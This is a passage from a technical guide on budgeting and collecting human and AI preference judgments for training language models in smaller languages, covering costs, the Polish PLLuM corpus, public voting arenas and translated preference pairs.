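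Overhead of 30% may be too low where annotators live far apart or have poor internet access. A speech project in Kenya (*AfriVoices-KE*, 2026) paid 700 shillings per participant who finished the required recordings to recruitment coordinators for languages such as Maasai and Somali. It also covered field staff's daily costs for airtime, meals, venues and accommodation. It paid 10 shillings, or 8 cents, for a written prompt with its English translation. At that price, 10,000 prompts would cost $800, about a tenth of the sum in the table.

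### Published prices

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues used 2023 list prices to estimate that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. For the human label, they applied Google Cloud's charge for text classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, to a document and two summaries totaling 304 words. For the AI label, they priced two calls to GPT-4, swapping the order of the summaries between calls to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators. Both figures are now out of date, especially the one for AI labels.

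Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent, in *HRLAIF*, put the cost of human annotation for a mixture of Chinese and English data at 6.3 yuan per pair, with three annotators on each pair. For a prompt with nine answers, which make 36 pairs, an AI judge built on GPT-3.5 cost 0.32 to 0.35 yuan. They put the human cost for such a prompt at about 150 yuan, which doesn't match their price per pair, since 36 pairs at 6.3 yuan come to about 227 yuan.

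In 2025, Liu and colleagues estimated that a human-annotated pair costs $0.10 to $0.70. The highest recent figures come from Lambert's 2026 textbook, which puts a single piece of human preference data at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. It puts AI feedback at less than $0.01.

Prices for smaller languages are harder to find. The Norwegian study gives no price per pair, but it reports hourly pay of 236 kroner. Each judgment took 3 to 4 minutes, so it cost 12 to 16 kroner, and the pay for all 1,500 judgments came to between 17,700 and 23,600 kroner.

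| Source | Year of prices | Language | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | English | $0.67 per judgment | $0.06 per pair |
| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | English | About $0.17 per judgment or rating | About $0.013 per pair |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Chinese and English | 6.3 yuan per pair (three judgments) | 0.32–0.35 yuan per 36 pairs |
| Samuel and colleagues | 2025 | Norwegian | 12–16 kroner per judgment, pay only | – |
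| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | Over 95% English | $0.10–0.70 per pair | – |
| Lambert | 2026 | Not specified | $1 or more per item, above $10 per prompt at the high end | Under $0.01 per item |

Prices vary partly because some cover a single judgment, while others cover a pair with three judgments or a prompt with 36 pairs. A price quoted only "per item" could mean any of these. Text length also explains some of the variation. At Google's rate, two of the 50-word answers that Bansal and colleagues used would have cost about $0.22, not far from the $0.17 they paid on average.

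The Skywork figures are also low for other reasons. The researchers did some of the work themselves, unpaid. If the top price of $0.70 was for the longest judgments, which took five minutes, the rate was only $8.40 an hour. Annotators could also use search engines and AI assistants, and an AI model had often checked factual answers in advance. Few smaller languages would allow these shortcuts, since an assistant that writes clumsy Basque, for example, is little help in judging how well a Basque answer is written.

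In their budgeting advice, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for each pair checked by a person, about a ninth of the $4.38 in pay for a triple-judged pair in the table of worked budgets. In their example, half of a $50,000 budget goes to 50,000 human-checked pairs and half to 500,000 pairs labelled by AI at $0.05 each, which leaves no money for the several million further pairs that the example also includes.

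Lambert's prices come from a market in which specialist suppliers recruit and manage the annotators and add a margin. He describes a contract of about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones. Buyers will probably discard more data from the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want. Suppliers tend to put large customers first, so a new buyer with a small order may have to wait. The standard terms often forbid the buyer to release the data, which could rule out a contract for a publicly funded language project.

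If the budget is $70,000 and the language has a few dozen available annotators, hiring them directly is the more realistic option. An AI judge at Lambert's price would label the same 10,000 pairs for less than $100, or somewhat more in scripts that tokenizers split into many tokens. The price difference is so large that the choice between people and AI depends almost entirely on whether the AI's judgments are good enough in the language.

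### Paying for written answers instead

The same native speakers could write example answers for instruction tuning. Judging a pair is usually easier than writing an answer, but a pair may need several judgments. Three judgments at 3.5 minutes each take 10.5 minutes of paid time, so an answer that takes less time to write costs less than a pair judged three times.

Assuming a good answer takes 15 minutes to write, it costs $6.25 at $25 an hour. A pair costs $4.38 with three judgments and $1.46 with one. The 1,750 hours in the main example are enough for 10,000 triple-judged pairs, 30,000 single-judged pairs or 7,000 written answers. A pilot should measure writing times as well, because they vary widely between, for example, a one-line reply to a friend and a page about tenancy law.

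When all of the model's own answers are clumsy, the money is better spent on written answers than on judgments. Written answers also stay useful longer, because instruction tuning doesn't depend on the model's own answers and a team can reuse the examples for the next model. Judgments are the better choice if some of the model's answers are already good. A team in between could spend the first few hundred hours on writing, then start judging once the model produces some answers worth choosing.

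### New pairs for a new model

Preference pairs go out of date because models differ in their typical phrasing, length and mistakes. Lambert advises collecting judgments on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Comparing two phrases that a new model would never use does little to correct that model's mistakes.

This happens even within a single project. As training moves the language model away from its early answers, a reward model trained on those answers becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". One remedy is to collect new judgments on the latest answers and retrain the reward model. Meta, for example, collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

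Small teams can't manage 14 stages, but they can hold back part of the budget. A team planning 10,000 pairs might collect 5,000 from the instruction-tuned model, train on them, and then collect 5,000 from the newly trained model. Total annotator pay stays the same, but the project takes longer because annotators have to wait while the team trains the model and samples new answers. Part-timers may find other work in the meantime.

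Changing the base model is more expensive. The prompts, guidelines and annotator training can be reused, but the judgments may have to be collected again. In the budget for 10,000 pairs, judging and its overhead account for $56,875 of the $72,291, so collecting all the judgments again would cost nearly 80% of the original total.

A team may not need to replace all its old preference pairs. Geng and colleagues got gains from weaker models' answers, which suggests that old pairs can still improve a new model. A sensible first step is to train the new model on the old pairs and compare it with its instruction-tuned version on a small test set. If the old pairs still help, the team has saved tens of thousands of dollars. Otherwise, it can spend on new ones. A team that expects to change models within the year should buy fewer pairs now.

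### Choosing which pairs to judge

A model learns more from some pairs than from others. If one answer is in fluent Norwegian and the other in English, the annotator's choice is predictable, so the label adds little information. In active selection, a team uses what it has learned so far to choose which pairs to send to annotators next. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats this as the problem of training a good reward model with as few human labels as possible.

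A simple rule is to prefer annotating pairs whose outcome is uncertain. If the reward model gives one answer a probability $p$ of winning, $p(1-p)$ measures the uncertainty. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95, so by this measure annotating one evenly matched pair is worth about as much as annotating five pairs whose outcome is nearly certain.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested such a rule in a simulation. They gave 100 items hidden quality scores, generated noisy comparisons between them and tried to recover the scores. Their best method worked in rounds, using the results so far to pair items when it was uncertain which would win. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better.

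That evidence is too weak to justify expecting a six-sevenths cut in an annotation budget. The simulation had no human annotators or language model, and it could compare any item with any other, whereas annotators in preference tuning compare answers to the same prompt. A prompt with four answers has only six possible pairs, and a team needs to learn about thousands of different prompts. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) comes closer to the real task and reports higher reward-model accuracy for a small number of comparisons, but it also used a stand-in for human annotators.

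The Skywork project used a related method on real preference data. Its team trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs that it ranked wrongly or with low confidence, and searched a large pool for similar pairs to label next. Each wrongly ranked pair led to eight new ones. A correctly ranked pair led to four if the model gave the preferred response a probability of 0.6, and to one if the probability was 0.9. AI models labelled the new pairs, using similar human judgments as examples, but a team could have people label them instead.

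Selection and checking together made a large difference there. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. With 290,000 checked pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion. The comparison doesn't show how much selection contributed, because both the selection of pairs and the quality of their labels changed.

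A reward model's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which pairs to annotate, because it can be high when the two answers are equally good as well as when labeling the pair would improve the model. Equally good answers are slow to judge and often end in a tie. Liu and colleagues found many pairs in which both answers asked the user for clarification and differed only in wording, and they discarded any pair that an annotator couldn't decide on. In a smaller language, an early reward model may also perform too poorly in the language for its uncertainty to be informative.

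A small team can get some of the benefit without a special algorithm. It can sample several answers to each prompt, remove near-duplicates and answers in the wrong language, and have annotators judge a random first batch. After training a reward model on that batch, the team can draw part of the next batch from the kinds of prompt where the reward model does worst. Some pairs in every batch should still be chosen at random, because a test made up only of difficult pairs misrepresents ordinary use. In the worked budget, every 1,000 pairs that don't need annotating save $4,375 in pay.

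The same principle applies to the number of judgments. If annotators must choose one of the two answers, a third judgment can change the majority only when the first two disagree. With agreement at 73%, asking for a third judgment only in those cases reduces the average from 3 judgments per pair to 2.27. For 10,000 pairs, that saves about 425 hours, or $10,600, without changing any labels.

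## Collecting preferences from native speakers

A team can hire people to judge its pairs or ask for volunteers. Hiring requires the team to find native speakers, train them and check their work, but gives it control over each step. Volunteers usually vote in an arena, where they compare answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Their judgments cost far less, but the team has little control over who votes, what they vote on, or how carefully they judge.

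Poland's PLLuM consortium has published a detailed account of its hiring. Kocoń and colleagues describe it as part of the whole project, while *PLLuM-Align* (Seweryn, Kołos and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the preference data. Two smaller collections were built differently: the multilingual part of Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* and the Indonesian dataset in *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025).

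| | Polish corpus | Nvidia's multilingual part | Indonesian dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mostly written by annotators | Taken from ShareGPT | 522, written or adapted by native speakers |
| Answers per prompt | 4 to rank, 2 to rate, or 3 per turn of a conversation | 2 | 5 |
| Judges | Consortium staff and agency workers | 3 to 5 fluent speakers per sample | Two groups of native speakers, both covering every prompt |
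| Verdict | A ranking, scores on seven criteria, or a choice | Six degrees of preference, or "neither is valid" | Scores for relevance and fluency, plus the best answer |
| Size | About 94,400 pairs | 8,063 samples in 13 languages | 4,099 pairs |

### Prompts and answers

Annotators wrote most of the Polish prompts by hand. The prompts covered facts about Poland and the wider world, writing tasks such as emails and speeches, and difficult material such as political controversies, stereotypes and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. For the safety prompts, the guidelines encouraged slang, regional expressions and typing errors, because people who make harmful requests don't always write standard Polish.

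The consortium wrote 88,365 prompts, but annotators rated or ranked answers to at most 28,312 of them (32%). The gap was widest for general-knowledge questions about the world outside Poland, where annotators judged answers to at most 2,727 of 33,163 prompts. A team that pays for prompts should write them in batches, no faster than annotators can judge the answers.

Reusing existing prompts is cheaper. Nvidia took its multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that raised the Finnish team's legal doubts. The prompts date from before April 2023, when chat models were weaker in most languages, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that users may have kept their requests simple for that reason.

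The Polish team sampled answers from several open models. It sometimes instructed them to be biased, misleading, long-winded, curt or incoherent, to get a wide range of quality. Such answers make judging easier, but a team shouldn't put one in every pair, because the model it is tuning rarely has those faults.

Annotators found it hard to compare four long answers on one screen. Seweryn and colleagues worried that tired annotators would favour the first or last answer, so they switched to simpler prompts that produced shorter answers. Annotators then worked faster and more carefully, but the data contain less evidence about long answers. A team whose users want reports or essays might do better to keep the long answers and show two at a time.

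### Choosing and training the annotators

The two Polish papers report staffing differently. Kocoń and colleagues mention 33 prompt writers and 70 applications for the annotation work. Seweryn and colleagues mention 50 prompt writers and 70 annotators, 31 of whom worked for an agency.

Applicants had to do a sample of the job. They scored some answers, corrected the language of others, wrote a better answer where the models had failed, and explained their low scores. This tested their writing as well as their judgement, which matters when the job includes replacing bad answers.

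Successful applicants then completed a calibration round of 100 items that experts had already labelled. Each annotator got individual feedback, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough moved on to the main annotation. At 3.5 minutes per item, a round of that size costs about six hours of pay per person. Senior annotators later spot-checked the finished work for extreme scores, frequent ties and signs of fatigue.

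The consortium kept controversial, toxic and adversarial prompts for specially trained staff at NASK, one of its member institutes. Outside annotators saw only neutral prompts. This protected them from distressing material and gave the hardest cases to experienced staff. But it also let a small group from one institute decide how the model should handle Poland's political disputes. A team that copies the arrangement could at least recruit that group from different regions and political backgrounds.

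### Ranking, rating and conversation

The Polish annotators did three kinds of task:

- **Ranking.** An annotator put four answers in order of correctness and helpfulness. Fluency, safety, fairness, coherence and length served mainly to separate answers that were otherwise equal.
- **Rating.** An annotator scored a single answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, language, safety, fairness, length, coherence and helpfulness. The answer with the higher average became the chosen one.
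- **Conversation.** An annotator chatted with three models at once, picked the best reply at each turn and continued from there, for about seven turns on average.

In the ranking and conversation tasks, annotators could write their own answer if none was acceptable, but they could not use another language model to write it. They also checked facts thoroughly, which slowed the work and limited the size of the dataset.

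Ranking produced far more training pairs than rating. In the October 2024 version, 8,757 rankings yielded 55,067 pairs, while 10,242 ratings yielded 2,307. A ranking of four answers gives up to 6 pairs, or 10 if the annotator adds a fifth answer, which automatically ranks first. However, pairs from the same ranking share a prompt and reuse the same few answers, so a model learns less from six of them than from six pairs with different prompts. The team therefore also made a stricter subset that pairs the best answer with one randomly chosen worse one.

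Rating can also make the better answer in a pair lose, because different annotators scored the two answers and one may have been stricter. Averaging can also hide a serious fault. An answer that scores 1 for correctness, 2 for helpfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4.0, which beats the 3.86 average of a correct answer that scores 3 for language and 4 for everything else. Kocoń and colleagues plan to exclude pairs with the lowest scores for correctness or helpfulness from later versions.

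Ratings are still useful for finding out why an answer is bad, but direct comparisons use annotators' time better when the goal is to build preference pairs. The budget should allow for skipped items. The Polish rules let annotators skip up to 40% of rankings, and at that limit a team has to prepare 167 items to get 100 completed rankings.

Nvidia asked annotators to rate one of two answers as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or to say that neither was valid, and to give a short reason in English. The guidelines told them to penalise replies in the wrong language. These ratings let a team leave out weak preferences, which a plain choice between two answers doesn't allow.

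### What the Polish pairs changed

The consortium tuned its final models with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Its loss combines imitation of the chosen answer with a penalty that depends on the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

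Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison term. If $p$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.25 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 1/3, their ratio is 3, and the comparison term is $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.29. If training changes these values to 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio rises to 6 and the term falls to about 0.15.

Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, report that ORPO worked best when the team applied it after ordinary instruction tuning, and that it beat DPO and PPO in their experiments. They also compare four models before and after this step:

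| Model | Questions on Polish language and culture answered correctly | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-PLLuM 8B | 58.0% → 60.7% | 78.6% → 0.8% | 1.2% → 5.3% |
| PLLuM 12B | 56.3% → 59.5% | 77.6% → 1.0% | 0.6% → 3.3% |
| PLLuM 8x7B | 67.2% → 68.2% | 70.6% → 0.8% | 0.6% → 8.7% |
| Llama-PLLuM 70B | 65.2% → 66.3% | 70.7% → 0.8% | 0.4% → 5.2% |

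Safety improved most by far. The instruction-tuned models gave unsafe answers to more than 70% of 18,656 harmful prompts, and the preference-tuned ones to about 1%. Mistral's and Meta's own chat versions of the same base models gave unsafe answers to between 20% and 32%. The improvement is to be expected, because the corpus contained many sensitive prompts. The preference-tuned models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. The 8x7B model refused about one in twelve, which users would notice.

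The gains on language and culture are small, at 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points, and may partly reflect longer answers. The test checks whether an answer contains certain words, and Pęzik and colleagues point out that a wordier model is more likely to include them. With the same instruction data, further pretraining on Polish had raised the 12B model's score much more, from 22.3% to 56.3%.

On the consortium's benchmark of 16 Polish tasks, three successive versions of the 8x7B model gained an average of 4.3, 3.2 and 1.8 points from preference tuning. Nearly all of the newest version's gain came from one text-generation task, which improved by 26.5 points, while the other 15 tasks improved by an average of 0.1 points. Many of those 15 tasks have short, fixed answers, which preference tuning does little to improve.

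Preference tuning also brought English-style punctuation back into some answers. Fewer than 100 carefully written emails had taught the instruction-tuned model several rules of Polish email, including starting the line after "Szanowny Panie," ("Dear Sir,") with a lowercase letter and putting no comma between "Pozdrawiam" ("Regards") and the sender's name. Pęzik and colleagues trace the return of English punctuation to the candidate answers, which came from models trained mainly on English.

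The Polish guidelines made fluency a secondary criterion, which may have added to the problem, since annotators following them would choose a correct answer with English punctuation over a less helpful one in perfect Polish. ORPO then trains the model to imitate the whole chosen answer, including its punctuation. A team can reduce this effect by having annotators correct the wording of chosen answers before training, though this takes longer than judging alone.

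Outside teams can reuse only a small part of this work. The public release contains about 4,300 pairs, less than 5% of the total.

### Asking the public to vote

The Basque arena ran for 14 days and was open to anyone who spoke the language. Participants first reported their education and level of Basque. About 1,680 people made 12,890 judgments, or nearly eight each. At 3.5 minutes per judgment, the same work would have taken paid annotators about 750 hours.

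Sainz and colleagues asked separately which answer had better content and which had better Basque, and allowed ties on both questions. When the two judgments conflicted, they also asked which answer was better overall. Separate questions suit a language in which models still make mistakes, because a team can later train on the language judgments alone if clumsy wording is the main problem.

The organisers offered prizes based on activity. This brought in more votes, but it also attracted users who voted as fast as they could to win. The team had to find and ban them using automatic rules and manual review. A prize draw open to everyone who casts a modest number of votes would give people less reason to cheat. Recording how long each vote takes also helps, since nobody can compare two long answers in three seconds.

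France has run its arena continuously since October 2024. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a public service of the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate. Visitors need no account and get no reward. They enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers, continue the conversation if they wish, and then vote. The site names the models and estimates the energy each one used only after the vote. By 7 February 2026, it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French.

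Much of that success comes from outreach. Schools and universities use the site in class, and a national digital-skills platform has built it into an AI course that is expected to have 1.5 million students in 2026. A research group that runs the same software without such partners is unlikely to get similar numbers.

In November 2025 the French team began adapting the interface to other languages with partners in each country, starting with Denmark. The team aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes per language. In February 2026 it had 1,240 prompts in Danish, so it was not yet clear whether the platform could attract many users in a smaller language.

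The data carry an open licence, but answers from proprietary models and some open ones can be used for analysis and evaluation, not for training. In February, 29 of the 104 models were proprietary. If the site paired all the models at random, only about 52% of comparisons would be between two non-proprietary ones, and the restrictions on some open models would lower that share. A team planning its own arena for training data should therefore choose models whose licences allow it, and include its own model among them.

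### When agreement is low, or too high

Low agreement is the usual sign that something has gone wrong with paid annotation. The raw percentage is hard to interpret, because two people who guess will still agree half the time on a choice between two answers. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected from chance, $D_e$:

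$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both answers are equally likely to win, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators corresponds to $1 - 0.27/0.5$, or 0.46.

Nvidia's multilingual part has a much higher kappa, 0.857, but the two figures aren't comparable. Nvidia's version of kappa penalises small differences between annotators only lightly. More importantly, the team calculated it after discarding much of the disagreement. It kept only the three most similar verdicts on each sample, and dropped the sample if even those were more than two points apart. For example, if five annotators gave −3, −2, 1, 1 and 1, where negative numbers favour one answer and positive numbers the other, the cleaned data would contain only the three 1s, which agree perfectly.

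This filtering may produce good training data, but the resulting kappa is a poor measure of how often speakers of a language share a preference. A team should calculate agreement before it removes any samples. It should also keep some of the removed samples, because they show where native speakers' preferences differ.

The Indonesian figures are higher still, at 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. They compare two groups of annotators, and Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators were few and came from a narrow part of the population. People with similar backgrounds are likely to agree more than Indonesian speakers in general would. Reporting the two criteria separately is still good practice, because a single score would have hidden that annotators agreed less about what counts as natural Indonesian than about whether an answer was relevant.

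Kocoń and colleagues say their recruitment and training laid the basis for high agreement. The percentages in their evaluation chapter, from 63.2% on conciseness to 100% on false refusals, measure how often people agreed with an AI judge, not how often annotators agreed with one another. Annotators who have been calibrated to match expert labels will also agree with one another partly because they have learned the experts' taste.

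Verdicts near zero are another warning sign. In the English general, science and code parts of Nvidia's dataset, most verdicts clustered around a clear preference for one answer. In the multilingual part they clustered around zero, meaning that annotators often found one answer only slightly better or disagreed about which was better. Averaging can turn such verdicts into a tie. For example, −1, 1 and 1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0. Nvidia excluded these ties when it trained reward models.

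*HelpSteer3-Preference* offers two explanations. A different supplier handled the multilingual part and may have trained its annotators to be more cautious, or the prompts may have been so simple that the answers hardly differed. A team can check which applies to its own data by including some pairs with an obvious winner. If annotators hedge on those too, they need better instructions. If they judge them firmly, the ordinary pairs are too similar and the team should sample more varied answers.

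A large multilingual dataset can also contain very little data for some languages. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part of Nvidia's dataset, while Polish makes up 2.2% and Indonesian 2.1%, or about 177 and 169 samples. That is enough for a small test in either language, but too few samples to teach a model much about it.

### Whose preferences the votes record

Most of the Basque participants had a university degree and a high or native level of Basque. Their proficiency is an advantage for judging language, but their education is a problem if the model is also meant for people who left school at 16. Participants had given both details when they registered, so the organisers could see the imbalance and could have corrected it by giving some votes more weight.

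The French site can't do this because it collects no information about its users. Termignon and colleagues expect them to be more interested in AI than the general public. The outreach to schools also affects the topics, with science, technology and education making up 32% of prompt categories. Work-related questions are probably rare, since the site may publish anything users type. A team building an assistant for hospitals or tax offices would find little relevant material there, even if the site collected more votes.

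One or two optional questions, about age group and how often the person uses the language, would solve much of this and deter few people from taking part. Paid annotation needs the same check because its pool is smaller and a few people's habits can therefore shape the whole dataset.

### What wins a vote

Voters may also reward an answer's appearance. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined 137,293 French votes from compar:IA that had a clear winner. They extended the Bradley-Terry model so that the outcome depends on both the models and the look of their answers:

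$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \, \Delta_f\Big)$$

The strengths of the two models are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$. For each feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers, measured in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise with a difference of one standard deviation.

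| Feature | Considered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The figures shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so the figure for each feature considered alone includes some of the others' effects. The remaining effect is modest, since 11% higher odds would raise a model's share of votes against an equally strong model from 50% to 52.6%.

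Length mattered more in comparisons of shorter-than-average answers, where a difference in length of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% for longer answers. Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, had the strongest link to winning in the full model and hardly depended on length. Greater variety may reflect richer writing, or just topics with many technical terms.

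Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full model, its advantage was 15.8% when people voted after one prompt and 3.1% when they had continued the exchange. People may look past formatting once they have more information. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Better models may also organise their answers better, so none of this proves that formatting itself wins votes. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether correcting for presentation would bring the French ranking closer to independent tests of ability. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the corrected ranking agreed with those tests no better than the original did. A team that discards every vote for a well-formatted answer could therefore lose useful information about quality.

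Even a slight bias in the training data matters, because preference tuning can exaggerate it, as it did with bold headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. Real votes are far less one-sided than the pairs in that experiment, but data from paid annotators can have the same problem. The Polish models also became wordier after preference tuning, although conciseness was one of the annotators' criteria.

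In a few minutes, a team can count how often the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and how often it contains more bold text. If either figure is far above half, the team can add pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer won. It can also test whether formatting itself sways its judges by showing them the same text with and without bold. With 200 such votes, a share for the bold version below roughly 43% or above roughly 57% is unlikely to be due to chance.

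### Hiring or voting

The number of speakers limits voting more than it limits hiring. Basque has roughly a million speakers, and about one in 600 took part in the arena. At that rate, a language with 100,000 speakers would produce about 170 participants and 1,300 judgments, enough for about 430 pairs with three judgments each. This is probably optimistic, since the Basque organisers had support from a well-known research centre and a committed language community, and they offered prizes. For a language of that size, it makes more sense to pay five or ten good annotators and spend much of their time on testing.

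A short voting event is realistic for a language with around a million speakers, and it is good value for comparing models. Paying annotators $25 an hour for the same 12,890 judgments would cost almost $19,000. The organisers still have to pay for the models' answers and for staff to run the site, but they can save on development by reusing the open-source code from France. For training data, however, hiring annotators gives the team pairs from its own model, with known judges and no licensing problems, if the budget can cover a paid pilot of 1,000 pairs (about $13,600 in the worked example).

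A permanent arena suits languages with tens of millions of speakers and a public body willing to promote it for years. The French site averaged about 16,000 votes a month, only slightly more than the Basque event gathered in two weeks. A large number of speakers doesn't guarantee good data. More than 200 million people speak Indonesian, yet Wiyono and colleagues had to work with a small and narrow group of annotators.

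Safety data should come from paid, trained annotators, regardless of how many people speak the language. Volunteers choose their own prompts, so they may never ask the questions a safety team most needs to cover, and nobody should see disturbing material without preparation.

For general training data, the two methods work well together. Volunteers are good at supplying prompts, whereas the Polish project wrote its own by hand and produced far more than it could use. A team can run the volunteers' prompts through its own model and pay native speakers to judge the answers. This avoids the licence restrictions on other models' answers and the doubts about who voted, and it needs far fewer volunteers than training on their votes would. The 1,240 Danish prompts on the French site in February 2026 would already have been about enough for a pilot of 1,000 pairs.

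## Using English or translated preference data

A team that can't pay native speakers to judge answers can train on comparisons that already exist in English, either as they are or in translation. Okapi, the 2023 project that applied RLHF in 26 languages, used translation. According to Dang and colleagues, the Okapi researchers translated an enlarged version of Alpaca, an English instruction dataset, and used the model they were tuning to answer the translated prompts. They then translated its answers into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* that the resulting dataset has more than 40,000 pairs per language.

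Okapi's gains over instruction tuning were slight, and by 2024 multilingual models without preference tuning, such as Cohere's Aya 23, had overtaken its models. Dang and colleagues suspect that poor data were to blame. One weakness is that ChatGPT ranked only English translations of the answers, and translation can hide clumsy wording. But Aya 23 also differed from Okapi's models in its pretraining and instruction data, so its lead is weak evidence about whether translated comparisons work. Testing that requires comparing the same model before and after preference tuning, and teams working on Finnish and Basque have published such comparisons.

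### English pairs, Finnish pairs or both

The easiest option is to train on English pairs and hope that the improvement carries over. Zosa and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on Poro 34B, a model pretrained on a trillion tokens, 129 billion of them Finnish. Their baseline was a version instruction-tuned on 4,692 English conversations and 4,399 Finnish translations of them. For DPO they used 7,221 English pairs from HelpSteer2, with the dataset's helpfulness scores determining the chosen answer in each pair. They translated these pairs into Finnish with Poro itself and kept 6,037 after cleaning.

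The table gives the share of instructions that each model obeyed on IFEval and the share of Finnish prompts that it answered in Finnish.

| Training | English instructions obeyed | Finnish instructions obeyed | Answers in Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 39.97% | 34.48% | 95.68% |
| DPO on English pairs | 43.55% | 36.65% | 94.70% |
| DPO on Finnish pairs | 41.76% | 36.01% | 95.49% |
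| DPO on both | 44.69% | 37.80% | 95.49% |

English pairs alone raised the Finnish score by 2.2 points, slightly more than the Finnish pairs did. The percentages fit a total of 783 instructions, which would put the English pairs only five instructions ahead, so the order of those two runs means little. Training on both languages gave the best result, but that run used 13,258 pairs, about twice as many as either of the others, so the improvement may have come from the second language or just from the extra data.

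DPO was also the only refinement that worked. Adding random noise to the word embeddings during instruction tuning and computing the loss on the answers alone each lowered the Finnish score by nearly two points.

IFEval is a favourable test for English preference pairs, because an instruction to avoid commas means the same thing in any language. Its scoring program doesn't measure how well the Finnish is written. DPO also did not increase the share of answers in Finnish, as the last column of the table shows. Zosa and colleagues suggest this is because both answers in every pair were in the same language, so no pair penalised replying in the wrong one.

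### When the model barely knows the language

Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) used far more pairs for Basque in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*. They machine-translated UltraFeedback, an English dataset of model answers rated by GPT-4, to get 61,135 Basque pairs, then ran DPO on two 8-billion-parameter models. One, Llama-eus, had been further pretrained on about 521 million words of Basque and then instruction-tuned on 518,000 translated examples. The other was Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model with no added Basque training. A native speaker judged each model's answers to 100 prompts that the team had translated by hand.

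| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-eus, instruction-tuned | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| Llama-eus after DPO | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 chat model | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 chat model after DPO | 2 | 25 | 73 |

The same pairs improved the adapted model and, if anything, made the unadapted one worse. These are small changes on 100 prompts with one judge, but there is a plausible explanation. A model that already writes Basque well gives some probability to both answers in a pair, so making one more likely changes what it writes. If the model is weak in Basque, it gives almost no probability to either answer, so DPO may mostly make the rejected answer less likely and shift probability to text that is worse than both.

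This explanation remains a guess because Corral and colleagues measured only the answers. Their two models also differed in more than Basque pretraining, since only Llama-eus had been instruction-tuned in Basque. The study includes a version of Llama 3.1 that was trained on the 518,000 Basque instructions without the Basque pretraining, and it got 14 answers right. Running DPO on that version would have shown whether the instructions alone are enough preparation, but the team didn't do it.

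A larger comparison had similar results. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into each of five languages and trained three older open models on the English and translated pairs together. An AI judge then compared each model with its instruction-tuned version, so a 50% win rate means no change. Models trained with ordinary DPO won between 53% and 66% of comparisons in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. In Swahili and Bengali they won between 25% and 47%, so DPO made all three models worse in both languages.

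This makes it more important to have a native speaker read sampled answers before any preference tuning. If none of the answers is any good, tuning on translated pairs could damage the model as well as waste computing time. Even a successful run leaves a large gap with English. Meta's chat model got 91 of the 100 prompts right in English, while the best model in the table got 30 right in Basque.

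### What translation does to a pair

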